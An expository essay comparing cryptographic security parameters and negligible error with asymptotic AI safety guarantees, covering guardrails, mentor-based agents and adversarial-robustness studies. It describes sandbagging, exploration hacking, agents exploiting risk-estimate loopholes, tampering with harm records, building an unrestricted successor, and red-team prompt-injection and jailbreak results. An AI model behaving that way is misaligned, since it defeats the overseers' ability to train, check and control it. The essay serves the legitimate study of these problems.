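# Security Parameters and Negligible Error in Asymptotic Definitions of AI Safety

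## What a security parameter and negligible error are in cryptography

In cryptography, a security parameter is a number, usually written λ (lambda), that the designer of a scheme can raise to make attacks harder. In the simplest schemes it is the length of the secret key in bits. Cryptographers call a scheme secure when any efficient attacker's chance of breaking it becomes negligible as λ grows, where "negligible" has an exact mathematical meaning. AI safety can be defined in the same form, by calling a system safe if its probability of serious failure becomes negligible as some quantity grows. Whether this works depends on what could replace λ, such as the amount of training data and computation, the size of the model, or the resources of the people who check its work. It also depends on how fast the failure probability falls as that quantity grows, and on what a failure probability means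 for a single deployed system whose first serious failure may be irreversible.

### Guessing a key

Cryptographers define security using a security game, an imagined contest with exact rules between the honest parties and an algorithm called the adversary. In a simple game, the designer picks λ, and the honest party draws a secret key at random from the 2^λ strings of λ bits. The adversary is given the rules and λ but not the key. It guesses one string at a time and is told after each guess whether it was right. It wins if any guess is right.

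A wrong guess only rules out one string, so the order of guessing makes no difference, and an adversary that guesses q different strings wins with probability exactly q/2^λ. In *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, Rosulek considers a close variant in which the honest party draws a fresh string for every guess, and he adds up the chances of the separate guesses to get an upper bound of q/2^λ. Suppose the adversary can make 2^40 guesses, about a trillion. At λ = 80 it wins with probability 2^40/2^80 = 2^-40, which Rosulek likens to a royal flush in two consecutive games of poker. At λ = 128 the same number of guesses wins with probability 2^-88, about one in 3 × 10^26. Raising λ from 80 to 128 requires the honest party to flip 48 more coins and store 48 more bits.

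An adversary that can make q = 2^λ guesses can try every key and always wins, so security has to be defined against adversaries with limited resources. Rosulek illustrates these limits with Amazon's cloud prices from October 2018, at which 2^65 processor cycles cost about $130,000, 2^75 about $130 million and 2^85 about $140 billion. Testing one key takes many cycles. These prices don't give an exact boundary between feasible and infeasible computations. By convention, cryptographers call an adversary efficient if it is a randomised algorithm whose running time stays below some polynomial in λ, such as λ^3 or 1000·λ^7. The honest parties must also run in polynomial time, although the adversary's polynomial may be much larger than theirs.

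In the chapter *Private-Key Encryption* of their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell give a general template for defining security. A scheme is secure if every efficient adversary carrying out a formally specified type of attack succeeds with at most negligible probability. A definition based on this template must specify what counts as a break and what the adversary can do, such as see encrypted messages or request encryptions of messages it chooses.

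The definition requires security against every efficient adversary, and showing that exhaustive guessing fails rules out only one. In the guessing game, the bound q/2^λ covers all adversaries because they learn only whether each guess is right. A real adversary also sees encrypted messages, which depend on the key, and nobody has an unconditional proof of security for encryption with short, reusable keys. Cryptographers instead prove that any efficient adversary that broke the scheme could be used to solve some mathematical problem efficiently, such as factoring very large numbers, for which nobody has found an efficient solution.

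### Negligible and inverse-polynomial functions

Let f be a function that gives a probability for each value of λ. It is negligible if, for every constant c, there is some N such that f(λ) < 1/λ^c for all λ > N. In other words, f eventually stays below every inverse polynomial. The functions 2^-λ, 2^-√λ and λ^(-log λ) are all negligible. The function 1/λ^5 is not, because it never falls below 1/λ^6, and neither is 1/λ^100, which never falls below 1/λ^101. An error that shrinks only like 1/λ^c for some fixed c is called an inverse-polynomial error.

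Some functions are not negligible, yet do not stay above any inverse polynomial. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, give the example of a function that equals 1/λ when λ is even and 2^-λ when λ is odd. A proof that an error is not negligible thus shows only that the error is at least some inverse polynomial for infinitely many values of λ. The lecture slides *Security Notions* (2021) reserve the word "noticeable" for a function that stays above some inverse polynomial for all sufficiently large λ.

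Negligible functions are defined by comparison with inverse polynomials so that a negligible function f times any polynomial p is still negligible. If p(λ) is eventually at most λ^d, applying the definition to f with the constant c + d shows that p(λ)·f(λ) is eventually below 1/λ^c. Katz and Lindell regard this closure property as the most important feature of negligible probabilities. It means that an efficient adversary can repeat its attack polynomially many times and its total chance of success stays negligible. Similarly, a designer can build a protocol from polynomially many components, each of which fails with negligible probability, and the chance that any of them fails stays negligible. Both arguments add up the individual probabilities, so they hold even when the events are correlated.

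An inverse-polynomial error can add up to many failures over polynomially many uses. If the error is 1/λ^3 per use, then at λ = 128 it is 2^-21, or about one in two million. Over λ^4 uses, which is 2^28 or about 270 million, the expected number of failures is 128. Raising λ makes this worse, because the expected number of failures over λ^4 uses is λ. With an error of 2^-λ per use, the total failure probability over the same 2^28 uses at λ = 128 is at most 2^-100.

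The protection covers only polynomially many repetitions. Rosulek warns in a footnote that the two ends of a chain may not be close if it has exponentially many steps, even when the difference at each step is negligible.

Katz and Lindell concede that the standard choices are to some extent arbitrary. A theory in which "efficient" meant quadratic time and "small" meant at most 2^-λ would be reasonable but clumsy to work with, because a quadratic-time algorithm that calls a quadratic-time subroutine may no longer run in quadratic time, and two errors of 2^-λ add up to more than 2^-λ. Using polynomials also means that theorists don't have to specify the computer, since all reasonable models of computation can simulate one another with polynomial overhead. However, the standard definitions fit practice only crudely. As Rosulek points out, an algorithm that takes λ^1000 steps counts as efficient,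 while one that takes λ^(log log log λ) steps does not, even though the second is far faster at any practical key length.

### Why "eventually" matters

The definition only concerns what happens beyond some point N, and N can be large. The standard example of a negligible function, 2^-λ, stays below the inverse polynomial λ^-10 only from λ = 59 on. At λ = 20, 2^-λ is about ten million times larger than λ^-10. By λ = 128 it is far smaller, at 2^-128 compared with 2^-70.

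Negligible functions can also shrink at very different rates. Katz and Lindell calculate where three of them drop below λ^-5: 2^-λ at λ = 23, λ^(-log λ) at λ = 33, and 2^-√λ at about λ = 3500. The function 2^-√λ is smaller than λ^(-log λ) once λ passes 65,536, but a designer working with parameters in the hundreds or thousands would get a smaller error from λ^(-log λ), even though it vanishes more slowly in the long run.

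They also describe an artificial scheme that satisfies the asymptotic definition but is useless at small parameters. An adversary that runs for λ^3 minutes breaks it with probability 2^40·2^-λ, which is a negligible function. At λ = 40, the attack takes about six weeks and is certain to succeed. At λ = 50, it takes about three months and succeeds roughly once in a thousand tries. The scheme becomes secure only at larger values, such as λ = 500, where the attack takes over two hundred years and succeeds with probability 2^-460.

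Asymptotic security means that for every efficient adversary and every polynomial p, there is an N such that the adversary succeeds with probability below 1/p(λ) for all λ > N. The definition does not limit the adversary's success for λ up to N, and N may be different for each adversary and each polynomial. A negligible function remains negligible if its value is changed to 1 at any finite number of points, so a statement about the limit alone does not constrain any single system.

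### Computational and statistical security parameters

Many protocols have two security parameters, one computational and one statistical. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) write the first as κ and the second as σ in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure MultiParty Computation*, a textbook on how several parties can compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

The computational parameter governs attacks that the adversary can run offline for as long as its resources last, such as trying keys against an intercepted message. Typical values are 128 or 256. The statistical parameter governs attacks that offline computation does not help. For example, a cheating party may have to send a message before the honest party draws a random challenge of σ bits, and the cheating works only if the message fits the challenge. The cheating party gets a single try, which succeeds with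 probability 2^-σ regardless of its computing power, so designers usually accept a smaller σ, such as 40 or 80.

A value of 40 would be far too low for a key. At a thousand cycles per guess, searching 2^40 keys takes about 2^50 cycles, which costs $3.50 in Rosulek's price list. The same value may be tolerable for a live challenge, because every attempt requires another run with an honest party, who may notice the failed ones. But the risk grows with repetition, and over 2^20 runs (about a million), the chance that at least one cheat succeeds can reach 2^-20.

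A similar difference can arise when people check an AI system's work. A system that can practice against a copy of the checks is like the offline attacker, and more computing power may help it. A system that sees each check only once, with fresh randomness it could not have predicted, is more like the party facing a live challenge.

### Where the definition came from

The idea of judging a cipher by how fast the work of breaking it grows is older than modern cryptography. In 1955 the mathematician John Nash proposed this in letters to the US National Security Agency, which kept them classified until 2012. He wanted to sort ciphers by how the work of finding the key increases with the key's length, λ. He wrote that the growth is exponential at best and a small power of λ, such as aλ^2 or aλ^3, at worst. In the passages that Rosulek quotes, Nash considers how long an attack takes but not yet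 its chance of success.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984) combined the two in *Probabilistic Encryption*. They gave every algorithm the security parameter k in unary, as a string of k symbols. Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input, so this lets an algorithm take time polynomial in k itself. Their first definition uses two circuits of polynomial size. One looks for a pair of messages, and the other tries to tell their encryptions apart. Roughly, the system is polynomially secure if, for every polynomial P, no such circuits achieve a gap of more than 1/P(k) in output probability between the two encryptions.

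Their other definition, semantic security, compares games in which an adversary guesses a fact about a message it has not seen. In the baseline game, the adversary knows only how likely each message is. In the game that tests the scheme, it also chooses which fact to guess and receives an encryption of the message. The system is semantically secure if these advantages do not raise the adversary's chance of guessing correctly by an inverse-polynomial amount. Goldwasser and Micali proved that every polynomially secure system is semantically secure.

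Goldwasser and Micali's proof that their scheme is polynomially secure shows why the threshold has to be an inverse polynomial. The scheme encrypts a message of ℓ bits one bit at a time. Suppose an adversary can tell the encryptions of two messages apart with a gap of ε. Changing one bit at a time turns one message into the other in at most ℓ steps, so at least one step must account for a gap of ε/ℓ or more. Goldwasser and Micali turn that step into a procedure that predicts a hidden bit, beating a coin toss by about ε/(5ℓ). If ε is at least inverse-polynomial and ℓ is polynomial, then ε/(5ℓ) is also at least inverse-polynomial, which contradicts the assumption behind the scheme that nobody can predict the bit efficiently. With a fixed cut-off, such as one in a million, dividing by 5ℓ could push the advantage below the cut-off, and there would be no contradiction.

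Negligible success can mean that each adversary's chance of success is bounded by its own negligible function, or that one negligible function eventually bounds them all. Bellare (1997), in *A note on negligible functions*, showed that the two readings are equivalent for any list of adversaries. The adversaries can be listed as A1, A2, A3 and so on because each algorithm is a finite text. For every m, there is a point N_m beyond which the first m adversaries all succeed with probability below λ^-m, and these points can be chosen in increasing order. Setting δ(λ) equal to λ^-m between N_m and N_(m+1) gives a negligible function that eventually bounds each adversary's chance of success. It therefore makes sense to speak of a scheme's security level, and not only of its record against particular attacks. However, δ bounds each adversary only from that adversary's own starting point, so there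 need not be a single value of λ that is large enough for all of them.

### Five jobs of a security parameter

In these definitions λ has several roles, which cryptographers rarely need to distinguish. A quantity from another field can easily fill some of these roles but not others, so each role has to be checked separately.

1. The designer chooses it freely. Shoup (2004) describes the parameter in formal definitions as an integer tending to infinity, but when a scheme goes into use someone has to fix it at one value. Any value is available in principle, and the designer can pick it before deployment, without first having to discover anything about the world. Boneh and Shoup compare it to a dial that trades security against efficiency. The setting need not be secret: the adversary may know it.

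2. Raising it costs the defender little and the attacker much. Katz and Lindell illustrate this with an invented scheme in which honest parties run for 10^6·λ^2 cycles, while an adversary that runs for 10^8·λ^4 cycles succeeds with probability at most 2^(-λ/2). On 2 GHz computers with λ = 80, honest users need 3.2 seconds, and an attack of about three weeks succeeds with probability 2^-40. Now everybody buys 8 GHz computers. Honest users double λ to 160 and still need 3.2 seconds, but the attack now takes more than thirteen weeks and succeeds with probability only 2^-80. Faster hardware has helped the defender. This gap between the two sides depends on the problem underneath the scheme. Factoring has a polynomial-time algorithm on quantum computers, as Rosulek notes, so against an adversary with a large enough quantum computer no choice of λ would restore the gap for schemes that rest on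 factoring.

3. It indexes a family of schemes. For every λ there is a separate, fully specified scheme with its own sets of keys, messages and encrypted messages, and a single recipe produces all of them. Boneh and Shoup at first describe a cipher as having one fixed set of keys, and they retract this as soon as they need a formal definition of negligible. They have to, because the failure probability of one scheme is just a number. Only a sequence of such numbers, one for each λ, can be negligible or fail to be.

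4. The error survives many uses. Polynomially many attempts, messages or components leave a negligible total. The designer does not have to know in advance how many uses there will be, only that some polynomial in λ bounds the number. At λ = 128, with an error of 2^-128 per use, even 2^60 uses leave a total of at most 2^-68.

5. It can be translated into a real key length. Katz and Lindell observe that one can generally turn an asymptotic claim into a numerical bound for any chosen λ, because the proof contains the actual functions and not only their limits. Practitioners then work with a "security strength" in bits, where a strength of 128 means that the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. Barker (2020), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, sets out the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*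 lists the corresponding minimum sizes:

| Security strength (bits) | Symmetric cipher | Modulus for schemes based on factoring (bits) | Elliptic-curve key (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (legacy) | Two-key triple DES | 1024 | 160 |
| 112 | Three-key triple DES | 2048 | 224 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3072 | 256 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7680 | 384 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15360 | 512 |

The columns differ because the best known attacks differ. No known attack on a good symmetric cipher such as AES is much faster than trying keys, so the key's strength equals its length. Known attacks on an n-bit elliptic-curve key take about 2^(n/2) steps, so the key must be twice as long as the strength it provides. Factoring algorithms are faster still, so the modulus must grow steeply. Going from a strength of 128 to 256 doubles the length of an elliptic-curve key but makes the modulus five times as long. Raising λ takes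 the defender little extra work in every column, but the amount varies.

In practice, standards bodies use the table to adjust the security level they require. According to AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025), a software vendor's guide, NIST no longer considers 80 bits of security adequate, which rules out a 1024-bit modulus, and is moving the minimum to 128 bits by 2030. Users who follow the guidance keep the same kind of scheme but generate longer keys.

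The figures rest on the best published attacks, so a new algorithm could suddenly change a whole column. They are also less precise than they look. Laur, who prefers concrete security (explicit time bounds and success probabilities in place of limits), complained in *Cryptographic Protocol Design* (2008) that the field could not answer even a simple question such as what it would cost to break a modern 128-bit block cipher. Still, a designer who wants more margin against new attacks knows which number to raise and can work out beforehand what extra resources the increase will require.

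## Data, training time and compute as the parameter

Most proposals for an asymptotic safety guarantee use a resource as the security parameter λ. Under these proposals, a system will behave as specified once its developers have given it enough training data, training time or computation. Developers already decide how much of each to use, so this approach fits the way they work. The guarantee does not specify how much is enough, or what the system might do before it has that much.

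### Guarantees given enough resources

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out this approach in a 2025 post on its Alignment Team's research plans. The team uses the term "asymptotic guarantees" to mean proofs that a process will meet some specification if it has enough resources. Its examples of resources are the quality of human data, training time and neural network capacity. The team wants to guarantee honesty first, because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because overseers could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm.

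The team thinks these proofs are more realistic than full formal verification, which may be too hard to achieve, and stronger than tests alone, since results from current models may be too weak as evidence of safety. But an asymptotic proof describes an idealised training process, so somebody still has to show that real training behaves like the ideal.

For this reason UK AISI wants separate evidence, both theoretical and empirical, that training converges. Its proofs concern the equilibria of games, such as debates between AI systems in front of a human judge. A proof might show that honest answers win when everyone plays optimally, but not that training finds optimal play. Learning theory has results on when training gets close to the optimum, but only for convex problems, where every local optimum is a global one, and training a neural network is not convex. A model could also keep training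 away from the equilibrium, however long it runs, by exploration hacking (avoiding behaviour that training would then reinforce) or sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Cryptographers do not have this problem when they raise λ, because a designer who needs 256 random bits can generate them.

The team says it is still far from a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) built on such guarantees. For debate, existing theory predicts failure, because a dishonest debater can quickly produce arguments that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. If researchers solve this, the team expects learning theory to guarantee a success rate of 1−ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. That may not be enough in high-stakes settings, where a single dishonest output could cause harm. The team suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response is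 decisive, though an advanced model might be able to choose where its errors fall.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for a guardrail that checks every action an AI agent proposes and rejects those that are too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm depends on how the world works, which the guardrail does not know, so it considers many theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the guardrail updates to a posterior probability by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

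The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote gives the wrong answer whenever that member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate from any member always gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm, but then one absurd theory can block every action. The guardrail is less strict because it uses only the theories that remain plausible given the data.

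The proofs assume that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the true theory is among them with a prior probability above zero. The simpler of the two main results also assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With probability 1, there is some N such that after N observations the chosen theory never understates the true probability of harm. However, N depends on the data, and the theorem doesn't show how to tell whether the guardrail has reached it. The number of observations plays the role that λ plays in the definition of a negligible function, which has to fall below a given inverse polynomial only once λ is large enough.

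N can be very large when failures are rare. Each observation raises the logarithm of the true theory's odds against a rival by a fixed amount on average. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two theories' predictions differ. Suppose the true failure rate is two per million observations, but the rate is one per million under a rival theory. If both theories start out equally plausible, it takes about 12 million observations for the true one to become a hundred times as plausible as the rival.

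The second result drops the independence assumption and holds from the first observation on. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a small probability δ. With probability at least 1−δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. This is because the reciprocal of the posterior does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.
2. Rank the theories by posterior, and shortlist each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it.
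3. The combined posterior is never more than 1. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory therefore stays on the shortlist whenever the event in step 1 occurs.
4. The highest harm probability on the shortlist is then at least the true one. With probability at least 1−δ, this holds at every time and for every proposed action.

Here δ looks a lot like an error that a designer could set to 2^-λ, but each extra bit of λ halves α. The paper's argument that the shortlist is finite implies a maximum length of roughly 1/α times a logarithmic factor. The number of theories the guardrail has to consult can therefore double with every bit, whereas an honest user of a cipher only has to store one more bit of key. The designer also has to set α below δ times the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory that is. In a related proposal, *Towards a Cautious Scientist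 AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2^-L for a theory that takes L bits to describe. If the true theory took 1,000 bits, α would have to be around δ·2^-1000 or smaller.

Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrail on a toy problem with ten actions. A hidden string of ten bits determines how much reward each action tends to bring, and a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward, while with α close to 1 it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem applies only when α is below δ/1024, which makes the guardrail very cautious.

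In the experiment, even a guardrail that was told the true theory let through many explosions when its threshold was a 10% chance of harm per action. As the paper notes, 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together carry a 93% chance of an explosion. In general, if the guardrail approves T actions at a threshold of C, the total probability of harm can be as high as δ + T·C. Here δ, the probability that the bound fails, covers the system's whole lifetime, but the risk that the designer accepts for each action adds up.

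### Unlimited compute, limited data

Bengio writes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, that the approach needs "only" asymptotic compute, not asymptotic data. Asymptotic data is unnecessary because the second theorem holds for any amount of data, including none. With little data, many theories stay on the shortlist and the guardrail blocks many harmless actions, so more data mainly makes it less overcautious. Compute matters because nobody can calculate exact posteriors over a realistic set of theories. Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate them, and expects the estimates to approach the exact values as the network gets larger and trains for longer. If this works, the growth in computing power that people fear will make AI more dangerous would also make the guardrail more reliable.

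The network is only guaranteed to be accurate in the limit. At any finite compute budget it can make mistakes, and Bengio distinguishes three kinds. It may give the right theories slightly wrong probabilities, which developers can estimate and allow for. It may give too much probability to an implausible theory, which mostly makes the guardrail more cautious. The dangerous mistake is to miss a plausible theory, since that theory might be the one that predicts harm. Developers cannot find a missed theory by sampling from the network, because the network almost never produces theories to which it gives a tiny probability. Bengio's remedies are to search more widely for theories during training and to make sure that the network considers every theory humans have written down. Neither remedy provides a formula for the probability of missing a plausible theory at a given compute budget.

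More compute could also help the agent that the guardrail is supposed to check. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that this agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Such an agent would be another offline attacker, targeting the network that estimates risk instead of a cipher.

Even unlimited data cannot settle some questions. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. If somebody tampers with the recording, the new data favour the wrong theory. A small enough α would help, since it keeps both theories on the shortlist until the tampering happens. If the true theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt.

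### Before the limit

Michael Cohen, a co-author of the oracle paper, had earlier asked in his post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* whether anything stronger than asymptotic safety was possible. He imagines an agent that correctly learns what humans value from its observations. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and they have a tiny but positive chance of flipping exactly the bits needed to write that sequence. So we cannot say that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, though, the rate of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner should be able to handle, so the agent may still be asymptotically safe.

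Cohen wanted to know what kind of theorem designers should aim for, and he said he was willing to take the risk of cosmic rays itself. One commenter objected to the title, because the post shows only that safety with probability 1 is out of reach. Cryptographic definitions of security support this objection, since they allow a negligible but positive chance of a break. Cosmic rays cause a different problem for a definition that requires negligible error. If the chance of a fatal bit flip is fixed, more training does not reduce it, and a failure probability that levels off at a positive number is not negligible, however small that number is. To reduce it, the designer would have to increase something else, such as the amount of error correction in the memory.

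The same commenter suggested a finite-time, probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. By time T, the agent would be within ε of the best possible behaviour with probability 1−δ, with δ shrinking as T grows. The commenter had not looked up the relevant results, but expected such guarantees to hold for Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and probably not for general environments.

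Another reply described an existing algorithm with a finite-time bound, called Delegative Reinforcement Learning. When the agent is not sure that an action is safe, it lets an advisor act instead. The bound limits the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy, and scales with the number of hypotheses the agent considers, not the number of states. It assumes that the advisor never falls into a trap or lets its communication with the agent be corrupted, and that the advisor has at least a small chance of taking the best action. Another proven version allows the advisor to make irreversible mistakes, as long as these are rare. One participant in the thread thought that all the safety guarantees came from relying on what the human had done.

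Earlier work by Cohen and colleagues showed why such algorithms need outside help. An agent that is certain to learn optimal behaviour in any environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. It learns by taking these risks in the period before the limit, so a faster computer would not remove the need for that period.

### An agent that yields to a mentor

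*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) therefore leaves exploration to one or more trusted mentors, which may be human operators or AI policies. The agent is based on AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number the designer picks. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for one step. A mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(-1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from the mentor.

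The safety guarantee concerns any event E that a computer program can recognise, such as the completion of some catastrophic sequence of actions. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. The agent considers an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until E first happens, then gives a reward of −L forever. The agent cannot rule this environment out before E happens, and assigns it a probability of at least 2^-K(E), up to a constant factor. If L is large enough, this possibility lowers the expected value to −1 and a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent's own policy never causes E until a mentor has done so, with no waiting period and no failure probability.

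They also prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. The agent's prospects may still be worse than the best mentor's by ε or more at some steps, but for any fixed ε > 0, the expected number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Ignoring constants and the small ε in the exponent, this bound is about 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion.

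The constants matter a lot because they include L. The bound on the sum of squared shortfalls over T steps includes the term 6(L+1)²·T^(2/3). No shortfall is larger than 1, so the bound is informative only once it is below T. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, which would be a very simple event, L has to be 2^20, or about a million. The term then stays above T until about 2^128 steps, and each further bit multiplies this number by 64. The agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees. The limit on how often it calls a mentor for safety reasons grows in proportion to L, so it doubles with each further bit.

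The guarantee weakens if a mentor causes E even once, and if mentors cause it enough times, the agent's own policy may cause it as well. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that a mentor may have to take over in a situation the agent has created, so they want to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event. They note that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that it avoids harmless new things as well as dangerous ones, including any result that requires more skill than its mentors have. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

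### Computation at answer time

Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and unlike training time, this can be changed from one question to the next. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer computation makes models harder to attack. The study used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason in text before answering, without training them against the attacks.

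The design is close to a security game. The researchers varied the model's reasoning effort and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the hostile text or the number of attempts, and measured how often the attack succeeded. In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer. Other tasks involved web pages with planted instructions, requests for prohibited information, and manipulated images.

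When the attacker filled the marked passage with misleading examples, the success rate of any fixed amount of hostile text tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted on web pages also failed almost completely at high reasoning effort in most settings. The researchers contrast this with larger training runs, which by themselves had done little for robustness.

The results were less impressive in tests with human attackers. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to break content policies while the model ran at five levels of effort, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

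| Requested effort | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the number of attempts. In cryptography, that is one more bit of security, which a cipher gains by adding one bit to its key. The percentages for the top three levels are too close to tell apart with 80 prompts each.

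The main result had several exceptions. When a request was for information that is harmful in some contexts and harmless in others, an automated attacker kept finding acceptable-looking versions of it, and more reasoning by the model hardly helped. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the model's policies. In security-game terms, it was unclear what counted as a break. In some arithmetic tasks, attacks at first became more successful as the model reasoned more, apparently because it needed a minimum amount of computation to work out the attacker's answer.

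The designer also doesn't fully control how much a model reasons. Attackers found ways to make the models think less or waste effort on unproductive thoughts. At all but the lowest setting, attacks were more successful on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on the typical case. OpenAI acknowledges in its web summary of the study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), that its control over the models' computation is imperfect. Zaremba and colleagues leave open whether an attacker's success always tends to zero.

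Later studies found that the benefit depends on the model and on what attackers can see. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, reproduced the benefit in smaller open models, but found that more computation consistently made the models less robust when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning. A longer chain of reasoning leaves more places where something harmful can appear. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the components of the attacked input resemble its training data. If so, extra computation would help least against unfamiliar attacks, which a guarantee most needs to cover.

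*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (February 2026) examines harmful requests that a model can recognise only by connecting information from different parts of a long text. More reasoning made the open model GPT-oss-120b safer, but the gains shrank as computation increased, and the model still gave some unsafe answers at higher reasoning effort. *RAPO* (February 2026) suggests that safety also depends on what the model reasons about, so extra computation does little if the model uses it on the attacker's task. On one benchmark, safety-related reasoning made up 36.8% of the reasoning text when attacks failed and 17.6% when they succeeded, and its share fell as attacks became more complex.

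### Comparison with the five jobs of λ

None of these quantities does everything that λ does in cryptography, and they fall short in different places.

| Job of λ | Training resources | Bayesian oracle (δ) | Golden Handcuffs (L) | Answer-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer sets it freely | Training time yes, data quality only partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but attackers can interfere |
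| Cheap for the defender, costly for the attacker | Not shown | No, the shortlist can double with each bit | No, the limit on mentor calls doubles with each bit | On some tasks |
| It indexes a family of systems | Loosely | Yes | Yes, but no computer can run them exactly | Yes, one model at several settings |
| The error survives many uses | No, ε adds up | δ does, the risk per action does not | Yes, until a mentor causes the event | No |
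| It translates into a real setting | No | Only if the prior of the true theory is known | Only if K(E) and C are known | By testing against known attacks |

The oracle and Golden Handcuffs do best on the fourth job, where the other two are weakest. An attacker who needs 22.6 attempts on average against a model at its highest setting would almost certainly succeed within a hundred, if the attempts were independent. The theoretical guarantees cover a whole lifetime, but they depend on numbers such as the length of the true theory of the world, or of a program that recognises every catastrophe. A developer can choose a key length from the best known attack, but cannot work out either of these lengths from anything measurable today.

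Data, training time and compute are hard to use as a security parameter because increasing them generally makes an AI system more capable, and in many safety definitions the system itself is the adversary. In cryptography, a longer key does not make the attacker any cleverer. Some AI safety researchers use "asymptotic alignment" to mean that a system stays aligned as its capability grows without bound, rather than just behaving well at its present level. The growing quantity in this definition is the adversary's strength, so the designer still has to find something else to increase that keeps the defence ahead.

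## Model size as the parameter

A model's size is its number of weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Developers choose it before training and often release families of models that differ mainly in size, so size, like λ, is fixed in advance and indexes a family of systems. As with data and compute, the objection is that increasing it usually makes the potential adversary more capable too. A guarantee stated in terms of size therefore needs an argument that a more capable model would not use its capability against the overseer, or that the overseer's checks improve at least as fast.

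### A predictor without goals

The most developed answer comes from LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) attribute the danger to hidden goals, which they think today's training methods encourage. Current models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for answers that please evaluators. The proposed "Scientist AI" would only estimate probabilities, using a predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior for a fixed prior and dataset.

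The design records most text in the dataset as "this author claimed X" rather than as X, so the predictor has to explain what people say without taking it as true. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no step may reward or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause in the world. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes and choosing between saved versions by how well they did after deployment. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

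The formal version of this rule uses symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must make no difference to training. The paper illustrates this with a number that moves left or right at random and that published predictions can influence. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from every side, because it would have to steer towards −5 in the same way. It could still steer towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

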